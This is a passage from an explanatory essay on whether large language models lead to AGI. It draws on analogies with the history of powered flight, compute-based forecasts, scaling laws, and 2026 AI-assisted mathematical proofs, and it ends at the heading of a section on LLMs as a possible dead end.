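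The New York Times made the best-known bad forecast two days after Langley's first failure. In an editorial titled *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, it reasoned that if birds needed thousands of years to evolve wings, mathematicians and mechanics might produce a flying machine in one to ten million years. The Wrights flew 69 days later, as IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* points out. But the editorial was mostly a joke at Langley's expense, and it also mocked Manly's cork jacket. The newspaper made a more serious mistake on 10 December, a week before the first flight, when it advised Langley to stop wasting his time, in an editorial also quoted in Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011).

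Optimists had been wrong for longer. In 1891 a mechanical expert quoted in *War and Aerial Ships* declared that a flying machine's speed would depend simply on the size of its propeller and how fast it turned, which ignored the problem of staying in the air. According to *The Story of Airplane Wings* (Greydanus, 2020), by 1900 inventors had patented dozens of powered aircraft, two airlines had started up and the French government had paid for a programme to build bombers, although none of them had an aeroplane that could fly. Langley, another optimist, wrote in 1897 that the highway overhead would soon be open. Powered flight did come soon, but not with the machine he expected.

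### Who could have known, and when

By 1896 a well-read engineer had good reason to think that powered flight was possible. Lilienthal had shown that wings could carry a person, Maxim had shown that an engine could lift a heavy machine, and Langley had shown that a small machine could stay up under its own power. This evidence was public seven years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, but nobody could tell from it how long it would take to learn to control an aircraft.

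The printed version of Wilbur Wright's lecture appeared in December 1901, two years before the first flight. A careful reader could have worked out roughly what remained to be done: improve the control, measure lift again, and fit an engine that several builders could already make. But the reader would also have had to pick Wilbur out from many other confident inventors. The best reason to believe him was that he reported his failures with numbers, including a glider that produced a third of the lift he had expected.

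The evidence became much stronger in August 1903, when the engineers' society published *Experiments and Observations in Soaring Flight* (Wright, 1903), Wilbur's account of the 1902 glides. It showed that the wings and controls worked together with a pilot on board. Anyone who read it and knew what engines weighed had about four months to predict powered flight. Few people knew both, and knowing the facts was not always enough. Even Chanute, who had watched the Wrights glide, didn't appreciate how much their system of control mattered, according to Bradshaw and Lienert.

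The Wright brothers themselves had good grounds for confidence from the autumn of 1902, more than a year before their first powered flight. According to Bradshaw, they were so sure of the 1903 machine that before leaving Dayton they wrote a press release announcing its success, which their father issued when their telegram arrived.

An outsider could not have predicted the date from this evidence. The date depended on whether the Wright brothers kept working after a discouraging summer, because no other inventor was improving at anything like their rate. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres in Paris in November 1906, but details of the Wrights' work were circulating by then, so nobody knows how long powered flight would have taken without them.

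Many people didn't believe in powered flight even after it had happened. *They Wouldn't Believe* attributes some of the American disbelief to Newcomb's authority, and to people who confused the Wrights' machine with a powered balloon. In France, Robert Esnault-Pelterie built what he thought was a perfect copy of a Wright glider. Bradshaw writes that when it failed, Europeans concluded that the brothers were bluffing. In 1906, more than two years after the Wrights had flown an aeroplane, Boltzmann's colleague Franz Exner doubted in an official report that one was feasible.

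## What do comparisons with flight show about AI?

People on opposite sides of the argument about AGI cite the history of flight. Some conclude that AGI could follow soon after computers become powerful enough, while others conclude that the present approach will never reach it. They mostly agree about how people learned to fly, but disagree about what in AI corresponds to the aeroplane, the engine and the destination.

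### The Moon, the catapult and the branch

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2020) writes that he usually expects human-level AI to take ten or twenty times as long as the next most pessimistic expert in a survey expects. In his analogy, AI research from 1956 onwards produced balloons, tethered kites and gliders, and deep learning then supplied an engine light and powerful enough for an aeroplane. Brooks expects this aeroplane to transform the world, as the real one did. But he compares human-level intelligence to the Moon, which no improved aeroplane will ever reach. Getting there takes rockets, which work on different principles.

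Aeroplanes can't reach the Moon because their wings and propellers need air, which runs out long before the Moon. The analogy holds only if current AI also depends on something that runs out before human-level intelligence, and Brooks doesn't say what that is. The aeroplanes of 1910 couldn't fly from Newfoundland to Ireland either, but John Alcock and Arthur Brown did it in 1919 in a converted bomber, after nine years of improvements to the same basic machine. In 1910, an aeroplane's failure to reach a destination therefore didn't show whether better aeroplanes could reach it.

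Brooks admits that he started with his beliefs and then found an analogy to fit them. The analogy illustrates his view clearly but adds little evidence for it.

He makes a better point about how little anyone knows about the difficulty of reaching AGI. If the Earth were twice as wide and equally dense, gravity at its surface would be twice as strong, and he thinks chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit. The speed needed for orbit would also roughly double, so by the rocket equation the ratio of a rocket's fuelled mass to its empty mass would rise from about 17 to about 300. On a planet four times as wide as the Earth, it would be more than 80,000. If AGI is like this, people who are moderately wrong about one unmeasured quantity could mistake a hopeless project for a hard one.

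A reader of Brooks's post replied that there is only empty space on the way to the Moon, whereas researchers working toward human-level AI will build many useful fragments of minds. The reader thought these fragments could become parts of the final machine, but could also encourage people to keep extending methods that won't get there, like building longer ladders to reach the Moon.

Dileep George, who co-founded the AI company Vicarious, worried about a badly defined goal. In *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?*, George (2017) responds to the common argument that brain research can be dismissed because aeroplanes don't flap their wings. He says inventors got the idea of flying without flapping from watching eagles soar. He also describes a cartoon in which a researcher ignores birds, writes down a definition of flight and ends up with a catapult. The catapult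 is useful and sends things through the air, but they can't stay up or steer, however strong the catapult is.

George was thinking of a network that had learned to play the video game *Breakout* at what its developers called human level. His group found that the network played much worse when they changed the brightness of the screen, a change that wouldn't trouble a person. He wanted researchers to say "human-level" only when a system learns from a few examples, copes with data unlike its training data and handles new tasks. The best language models of 2026 look less like catapults than that network did, because GPT-6 Astra did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. But George's standard also requires success on other kinds of new task, and Astra's much lower score on office workflows suggests that its abilities carry over unevenly.

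Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, raise another objection to the comparison, that the two fields have different goals. Aeroplanes beat birds in speed, range and cargo, but they can't fly through dense foliage and settle gently on a branch. That doesn't count against aeronautical engineers, who never set out to match birds, but AI researchers do aim to match people.

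If "flight" had meant everything a bird can do in the air, the Wright brothers' machine would have been an early step in a project that engineers still haven't finished. The choice of goal therefore moves the date of success by more than a century. OpenAI's charter definition of AGI, which concerns most economically valuable work, is closer to the goal of building a machine that can fly, because great strengths can make up for some weaknesses. Hassabis's definition requires all human cognitive capabilities, so it is closer to the goal of matching everything a bird can do.

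Many of the abilities that Zador and colleagues find lacking in AI are physical, such as building a nest or setting out chess pieces. AGI doesn't directly require these abilities if it is defined by intellectual work. But the researchers argue that abstract thought depends on skills of perception and movement that evolved much earlier. If they are right, a system without those skills will also fall short intellectually.

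### The engine and the brain

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo uses flight to argue that powerful AI could be near. He writes mainly about transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but he also applies the argument to human-level AGI. He presents the argument as a debate between two invented characters, Shorty and Longs.

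In the late 1800s, Shorty says that the key variables for flight are an engine's power and weight. Once engines match bird muscle in power per unit of weight, people should be able to build a flying machine, perhaps after a few years of working out the details. Longs replies that nobody knows how birds steer or how they soar without flapping, and that evolution took an enormous number of generations to produce birds. Today, Shorty says that the key variables for AGI are the size of a neural network and how long it trains. Once developers can train a network as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime, AGI should follow within a few years. Longs again points to how much nobody understands about the human brain.

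Kokotajlo and a research assistant collected data on the power and weight of historical engines and plotted them by date. Power per unit of weight rose steadily, and the first flight came around when engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that the Wrights' insight and experiments determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

He is more interested in what the brain's complexity shows about AI. Suppose that a simple network ten times the size of a brain would be as capable as the brain. Human brains would still be small, complicated and efficient, because a brain ten times bigger would use far more energy and make birth more dangerous. A childhood ten times longer would give the brain more to learn from, but fewer children would survive it. People would have complicated brains whether or not AGI needs a complicated design, so the brain's complexity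 is almost no evidence either way.

Kokotajlo therefore thinks that anyone who points to a missing feature has to show that AGI needs it and that researchers are unlikely to find it soon after networks are big enough and train for long enough. For example, people learn from much less data than neural networks do. That alone proves little, because aeroplanes use energy far less efficiently than birds and still carry passengers.

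Kokotajlo also describes a stronger version of the objection, in which an AI that ran a company would have to learn from scarce and expensive experience, and networks might remain inefficient learners even after growing a thousandfold. He thinks this is a good argument but doesn't accept it. He suspects that somebody in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that inventors would have to match birds' energy efficiency, or that flight control would take decades to solve.

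### Has computation already matched the brain?

Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" vague, so his milestone has several possible versions. The simplest multiplies the brain's computing speed by the length of a life. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated that speed for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match the brain's performance. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the total is

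10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* allows for a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, which gives 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

By published estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶. That would be about 20 lifetimes' worth of computation for GPT-4 and 500 for Grok 4, or 2 and 50 using the top of the range for a lifetime. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Google's language model PaLM, so developers had passed the simple version of the milestone by 2022.

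But Shorty asked for a brain-sized network and a lifetime of training, and the total computation used in training doesn't show whether developers have supplied both. That total depends roughly on the size of the network multiplied by the amount of data, so developers can reach it with a much smaller network and much more data. A person reading 3.5 words a second without stopping would get through 3.5 billion words in 10⁹ seconds, while developers train language models on trillions. A brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections between its cells. If each counts as one parameter, a model with two trillion parameters is 2% of the size of a brain.

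Training a brain-sized network by present methods would take far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, because larger networks also need more data. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive, using several estimates of the training compute it would require, which Epoch AI explains. She put the estimate based on a human lifetime at about 10²⁸ FLOP, partly because things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. For brain-sized networks, she estimated about 10³² FLOP if a few minutes of experience or less are enough to tell whether a change has improved the model, and about 10³⁷ if it can take weeks or years, as it might for a model learning to run a company. She gave 5% weight to the lifetime estimate and 65% to the estimates for brain-sized networks.

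Each version implies a different date for AGI. The dates below are based on the assumptions that Shorty's "few years" of details will take five years and that the computation used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year after Grok 4.

| Version of the milestone | Computation | Compared with Grok 4 | Reached | AGI expected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's speed over a lifetime | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1/500 as much | By 2022 | 2027 |
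| Cotra's lifetime estimate | 10²⁸ FLOP | 20 times as much | About 2027 | About 2032 |
| Brain-sized network, quick feedback | 10³² FLOP | 200,000 times as much | About 2034 | About 2039 |

The last row is doubtful, because nobody knows whether developers could pay for nine more years of such growth. However, Cotra's estimates assumed the training methods of 2020, and better methods need less computation. She expected efficiency to double every two or three years, which would have cut the requirement by a factor of four to eight by 2026. That would reduce a 200,000-fold gap to between 25,000-fold and 50,000-fold.

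The history of flight also suggests allowing more than five years for the details. Maxim's engine could lift a heavy machine in 1894, nine years before the Wrights flew. The same gap after 2022 would put AGI in 2031.

The end of 2027 will therefore test Shorty's simplest prediction. If nobody has built AGI by then, that would count against the simple version of the milestone but not the more demanding ones. Supporters who want to rely on a more demanding version should choose it now, because switching after a failure would be an ad hoc fix. They also need to choose a definition of AGI, since Brockman already believes that OpenAI has reached it.

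According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra's report was right about scaling and predicted the AI boom. This is a good reason to take computation seriously, but it doesn't show how much computation AGI needs.

### Was engine power the key variable?

Kokotajlo guessed that power per unit of weight was the key variable before he collected the data, and he counts the graph as a successful prediction. But he chose that variable already knowing that the aeroplane had succeeded and roughly when. Someone in 1895 could have chosen the lift of curved wings, control, or hours of practice in the air instead. The match in the graph is also less exact than it looks, because many of the figures for steam engines include the weight of a whole locomotive. Kokotajlo acknowledges that those points should be somewhat higher.

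Control is the strongest rival to the engine as the key to powered flight. Langley had a far more powerful engine than the Wrights but still failed. The Wrights had largely solved control by 1902 on a glider with no engine, so it is hard to treat control as a detail that follows once the engine is ready.

Kokotajlo answers that enough power makes the whole problem easier, because cruder designs can work. His example was a U-shaped craft with a low centre of gravity and a rotor on each tip. He later admitted that it wouldn't work, because a low centre of gravity doesn't keep such a craft upright. Small drones with four rotors have enough power to fly without good wings, but they still need a computer to keep them level by constantly adjusting the speed of each rotor.

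Kokotajlo can still be right about the decade. In the 1880s, steam engines were so heavy that even a perfect control system would only have produced a better glider. Powered flight needed both a light engine and a way to control the aircraft, so its date depended on whichever came later. If AGI is similar, the brain-compute milestone marks at most the earliest possible date, and developers could pass it while still lacking something essential. Hassabis's view that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs fits this reading of the history at least as well as Shorty's view does.

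However, computation may be more flexible than engine power. A stronger engine could not produce a design for a rudder, but researchers with more computation can try more network designs and keep the best. This works only when they have a reliable way to score the designs, as the maze experiments showed.

### What one success can show

People think of flight because it succeeded. They rarely draw lessons from failed imitations of nature, so a collection of famous inventions makes imitation look easier than it is. Kokotajlo calls his own case "weak evidence" and wants somebody to study other attempts to build things that already existed in nature.

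Nuclear fusion is a difficult case for Shorty's argument. Experimental reactors have been hotter than the centre of the Sun for decades, yet nobody has built a fusion power station. The usual reply is that the Sun is the wrong standard. It produces very little power per cubic metre and shines brightly only because it is enormous, so a useful power station has to do much better. This reply preserves the idea of a key variable but weakens the claim that matching nature is enough. Matching bird muscle was about enough for flight, but matching the Sun's temperature was not enough for fusion power, and nobody knows in advance whether matching the brain will be enough for artificial general intelligence.

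Evolution provides another reason for caution. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved flight separately, but human-level intelligence has evolved only once. This suggests that intelligence is harder to reach than flight, at least by natural selection. It is weaker evidence about engineering, because some things that hardly ever evolve are easy to build. People have made wheels on axles for thousands of years, for instance, though no animal has them.

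In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, used flight to argue that even people about to succeed often don't know how close they are, without claiming that AI resembles aeroplanes. His examples were Wilbur Wright's remark in 1901 that flight was fifty years away, and Enrico Fermi's belief in 1939, three years before he ran the first chain reaction in uranium, that one was probably impossible.

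Yudkowsky's explanation is that experts judge how far away an advance is by whether they can see how to achieve it, and they may not see how until shortly before somebody succeeds. The date of the advance also depends on what the best-informed people know, and most experts know much less. He therefore concluded that AGI may arrive without any warning that everyone recognises. He didn't conclude that AGI must be near, since people also say "fifty years" when something really is fifty years away.

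Yudkowsky's examples can be criticized for selection too, because they all come from projects that were about to succeed. Wilbur's remark is also weaker evidence than it seems, because he made it when he was discouraged. By late 1902 the brothers had good reason to expect success within about a year. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, since he allowed that people can sometimes forecast a year or two ahead. The brothers' case suggests that results inside a leading laboratory are better evidence than the opinions of outside experts.

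The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about AGI*, compares AI with the Apollo programme instead. Its engineers had theories of gravity and rocketry and knew how far away the Moon was. Evans thinks Isaac Newton could have checked from the rocket's specifications whether it would get there. Nobody can do this for language models, because nobody knows why they work so well, how much they can improve or how far they have to go. Like Brooks, Evans compares the goal to reaching the Moon, but he thinks language models might reach it.

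The theory has advanced only a little since Evans wrote in 2024. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that AI is still far from having a scientific theory. Developers can predict a model's average prediction error before training it, and researchers have begun to predict some benchmark scores, but they rarely predict anything else.

A project can succeed without a full theory. Biderman and colleagues point out that the Wrights worked from tables of measurements, and that a full theory of aerodynamics came later. But the Wrights knew how much their machine weighed, so they could tell from the tables whether a wing would lift it. AI developers have measurements too, but no known requirement to compare them with.

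### The assumptions that decide the answer

Changing one assumption in each comparison is enough to reverse its conclusion or seriously weaken it.

| Author | Goal | What decides success | Conclusion | Change that would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | The Moon | A new means of propulsion | Present AI won't get there | Put the goal across the Atlantic |
| Kokotajlo | Getting into the air by any design | Engine power per unit of weight | AGI may soon follow brain-level computation | Make control the key variable |
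| George | Real flight, not throwing | Coping with new conditions | Narrow successes mislead | Show one system handling many kinds of new task |
| Zador and colleagues | Landing on a branch | The abilities that birds have | Researchers should study brains | Accept speed, range and cargo instead |
| Evans | The Moon, at an unknown distance | A theory of thrust and gravity | Nobody can say whether language models will get there | Find out what AGI requires and measure it |

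The history of flight can't show which of these assumptions is true of AI, but it suggests what to look for. To support Brooks, somebody would have to identify what language models depend on as wings depend on air, and show that it runs out before AGI. To choose between Shorty and his critics, researchers could check what happens to each weakness as developers use more computation. A weakness that steadily shrinks is like a crude wing, which a stronger engine can make up for, while one that stays the same however much computation is added is more like the problem of control, which somebody will have to solve separately.

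## Why might large language models be on the path to AGI?

People who expect large language models to lead to AGI usually think the models' weaknesses will shrink as developers use more computation. Many are also impressed by the range of abilities that one training method has produced. A more modest argument is that even if language models can't reach AGI themselves, they will help researchers find whatever comes next.

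### What a scaling law predicts

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers increase its size, training data or training compute. According to *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), the curve for compute had an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the error by about 11%. The 2020 results favoured training very large models on relatively little text, and encouraged developers to build models such as GPT-3.

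In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion instead. One of their methods was to fit this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the prediction error, or loss: the average of the penalty −log *p* on text the model is trying to predict.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens the model learns from.
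- E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and a describe how much error comes from the model's limited size and how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- B and b do the same for the limited amount of data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a published chart and fitted the formula again:

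L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann's team built to test its findings, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. With these values, the formula gives an error of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or about 1.974. The table also shows the predicted error after one and two tenfold increases in both numbers. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so each increase takes about 100 times as much compute. The last column converts the error into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the actual next token.

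| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Predicted error | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.974 | 13.9% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.886 | 15.2% |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.848 | 15.8% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.817 | 16.2% |

Even a rise as small as 13.9% to 15.2% could come with a large gain in ability, which the formula can't predict. Suppose one token in every 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and a new model gives that token a probability of 90% where the old one gave it 1%. The new model will usually solve problems that the old one almost always failed, but this change lowers the average error by only 0.00045.

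Supporters of scaling can argue that a small further drop in prediction error may reflect a lot of new reasoning, because a model that already knows grammar and common facts can only improve on harder predictions, such as the next step of a proof or the last chapter of a detective story. This is plausible, but the scaling formula doesn't predict which abilities will appear, or when. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) describes the error as an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks, and the researchers also tested their models on the tasks themselves.

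Even the error is hard to predict far beyond the models researchers have measured. Hoffmann's team estimated E, the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, at 1.69, well below the corrected 1.82, because its fitting program stopped too early. The faulty constants also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the team's other two methods supported about 20.

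The problem remains even when the fitting is done correctly. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training results and looked for other constants that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute in the data. Under the most pessimistic curves, reaching a given error would take 14 to 146 times as much compute as under the most optimistic ones. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, that gap is roughly two to three and a half years, and it doesn't include uncertainty about what the model could do.

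### The bitter lesson

The broader argument for scaling comes from the history of AI. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods able to use more computation have eventually beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. He thought researchers favor built-in knowledge because they work on too short a time scale. The available computation hardly changes during a single project, so adding expert knowledge is the quickest way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and the built-in knowledge makes the extra computation harder to use.

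His examples include chess, Go and a speech recognition competition that the US defence research agency sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but they lost to entrants who used statistical models that needed much more computation. Deep learning later improved on those models with less human knowledge and even more computation. In computer vision, researchers similarly abandoned hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

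Language models fit the pattern of general methods outperforming hand-built knowledge well. Cyc's builders spent decades writing down common sense, and a general learning method with enough text and computation overtook their system. Researchers have often been wrong about what must be built by hand, so claims that a language model needs a hand-built module for planning or logic deserve caution.

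But Sutton's lesson is about which methods perform best, and a method can outperform others at a task without leading to general intelligence. Deep Blue is one of his examples of success, and its method went no further than chess. His examples also come from fields where success is easy to judge, because somebody wins the game or the transcript matches the recording.

Language models also match only part of Sutton's advice. He wanted agents that can discover things as people do, and warned against building in what people have already discovered. A model that learns from human text picks up many of those discoveries, even though nobody entered them by hand. Sutton has since criticised language models.

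### How scaling has changed

Between 2020 and 2024, scaling mostly meant building bigger models and training them on more text. Since then, developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning and on letting models reason for longer before they answer, neither of which is included in the formula above.

One reason for the change is that good text is limited, and training on the same text repeatedly soon loses its value, according to *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*. Reinforcement learning produces new training material from the model's own attempts at problems. Genewein and colleagues think this could get developers past a shortage of text relatively smoothly. Reinforcement learning is also closer to what Sutton had in mind, since AlphaGo improved in a similar way, by playing against itself.

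Better methods add to the effect of better hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation every year, that spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and that improved methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three. Together these make

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

so developers gain the equivalent of at least ten times as much computation each year. The researchers admit that nobody knows how this translates into abilities. If each new ability takes ten times as much computation as the last, tenfold growth produces steady progress. If abilities grow in proportion to computation, progress will be explosive.

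The progress since 2024 is weak evidence that scaling alone is enough, because reinforcement learning on checkable problems adds a different method rather than just more next-token prediction. It is better evidence that developers can keep extending language models with general methods that use more computation. This looser claim is easier to defend because almost any addition to the models would be consistent with it.

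Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that scaling a single model brings diminishing returns, and that systems of specialised agents are a better route to AGI. In their analysis, halving a model's error takes about 2ᵈ times as many examples, where *d* is the number of independent features that matter. A single model handling 20 features at once would need about a million times as many examples. If the problem divides into parts with five features each, specialised agents would need only 32 times as many.

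The advantage of multiple agents over a single model depends on generous assumptions. The comparison assumes that the problem has already been divided correctly and that each part goes to the right agent with almost no mistakes, while the single model has to learn without any indication that the problem has parts. Finding the right division is often the hard part, and a large network may also learn to divide problems internally. Since developers usually build such agents from language models, the success of multi-agent systems would extend the present approach more than replace it.

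### One method, many abilities

Language models already have much broader abilities than earlier systems, and these abilities all build on the same basic training. Genewein and colleagues list some of the harder tasks recent systems have done. One group used agents to translate Bun, a 500,000-line software project, into a different programming language in under two weeks. Other systems have improved methods for multiplying matrices, refined circuits in production chips, and proposed existing drugs as treatments for other diseases.

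The most striking new results are in mathematics, where answers are also easiest to check. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a fairly well-known problem about distances between points. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* treats this as the first success of its kind. Within six months, models had helped produce proofs for two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

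OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* describes how the company did it. About 100 agents first worked for 50 hours on a related, easier problem. About 10,000 agents then spent 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, exchanged 2.7 million messages and found a flow that breaks down. Another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

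This was a real achievement, but human mathematicians were already close. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Fields medallist Martin Hairer said that everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. OpenAI started its attempt after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. The mathematicians NPR spoke to believed OpenAI's proof was technically correct, but found its 166 pages so hard to read that they had learned little from it.

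In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta* report that most of them came from a single prompt, so people did very little to guide the model.

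On 20 November Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, describes where a certain function equals zero. If it is true, the number of primes below any given number stays as close as possible to a known estimate. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians prized such problems because solving them would probably require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection.

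According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some of which he could not yet explain. The proof is therefore good evidence of what Claude can do with an expert directing it, but weaker evidence of what it can do alone.

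### What other people have checked

The Riemann proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that there are several versions of the kernel in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. People still have to check that the statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis.

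The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the statement and the proof of the original Riemann hypothesis on 21 November, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. The Clay institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize, and its rules require a wait of at least two years.

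Outside checks of the other results vary a good deal.

| 2026 | Result | Who found it | Who has checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | A partial result on the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis | Claude | Anthropic's own mathematicians, and Lean |
| September | A fluid flow that breaks down, with an outside force acting on it | OpenAI's agents | OpenAI in Lean; outside mathematicians believe it is correct |
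| October | 722 manuscripts | An unreleased OpenAI model | OpenAI has released Lean versions of many, but not all |
| November | The Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude | The Lean and Mathlib organisations, and Rubinstein |
| November | A fluid flow that breaks down with no outside force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI | Nobody outside the team by late November, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* |

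These results count strongly against the claim that language models can only repeat or lightly rearrange what people have written. Nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, had thought he would not live to see even the partial version that OpenAI's model proved in October. He told the Hindustan Times, in *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

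Successes in mathematics and programming are weaker evidence of general intelligence, because work in both fields is unusually easy to check. A computer can verify a proof or test a program, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts, and the model can discard its own failures while it works. Success in both fields may therefore be closer to one piece of evidence than two. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. GPT-6 Astra's weak result on office workflows suggests that this is plausible.

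Large language models also have many abilities that a computer can't check as easily as it checks a proof. They translate, explain and summarise well, largely because people have written so many examples. The argument that the models are general would be much stronger if they became as good at long, poorly defined jobs as they are at proofs. Medicine would be a good test, since a new treatment can seem sound in theory and still fail in patients, and researchers may need years to find out.

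### Language models as research tools

Language models could help researchers reach AGI even if their own abilities stop short of it. To count as a step toward AGI, though, they have to do more than save researchers typing, since word processors also do that and are not considered an approach to AGI.

AI companies say their models already do much more. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out a well-defined task that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose the research priorities. In the same month Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Both companies relied on their own measurements, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Both also benefit if customers and investors believe their models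 are improving quickly.

In a small independent test reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they suggest why the companies' claims and the critics' doubts may both be right. Running experiments takes up a large share of the hours spent on AI research, but a paper with flawless engineering can still be useless.

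Better models could also speed up the research that produces the next models. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) judge that this feedback has so far been too weak to sustain itself. Suppose, for example, that a new model makes research 10% faster, and the extra research leads to a further gain half as large, then another half as large as that, and so on. The gains would add up to 20%. If each gain were nine-tenths of the last, they would add up to 100%. The process would sustain itself only if each gain were at least as large as the one before.

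Feedback that dies out would still be useful. In the second case, research ends up twice as fast, so the successor to language models could arrive years earlier. The stepping-stone argument therefore requires much less than a self-sustaining explosion, so Cunningham's conclusion doesn't refute it.

The kind of research the models speed up matters more. Genewein and colleagues say that most past gains in efficiency came from many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design that language models use. Agents are well suited to small changes, because they can try one, train a model and see whether the error has fallen. If AGI needs only more such changes, agents may be enough to reach it. But if it needs a different way of learning, thousands of agents could make language models steadily cheaper and better without bringing AGI any closer. The models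 would then resemble the robots in Lehman and Stanley's maze that stayed near the goal without reaching it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is less reassured by this limit. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. This is partly true, since researchers could test a method of continual learning by training a model with it and checking what the model remembers a month later. But a proof checker can reject a bad step almost at once, while a month-long test gives an agent only twelve results a year unless it runs many tests in parallel. Whether language models can find their own successor may depend heavily on whether anyone can devise quick, small experiments that reliably predict what will work in large models.

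## Why might large language models be a dead end, or only one part of what is needed?

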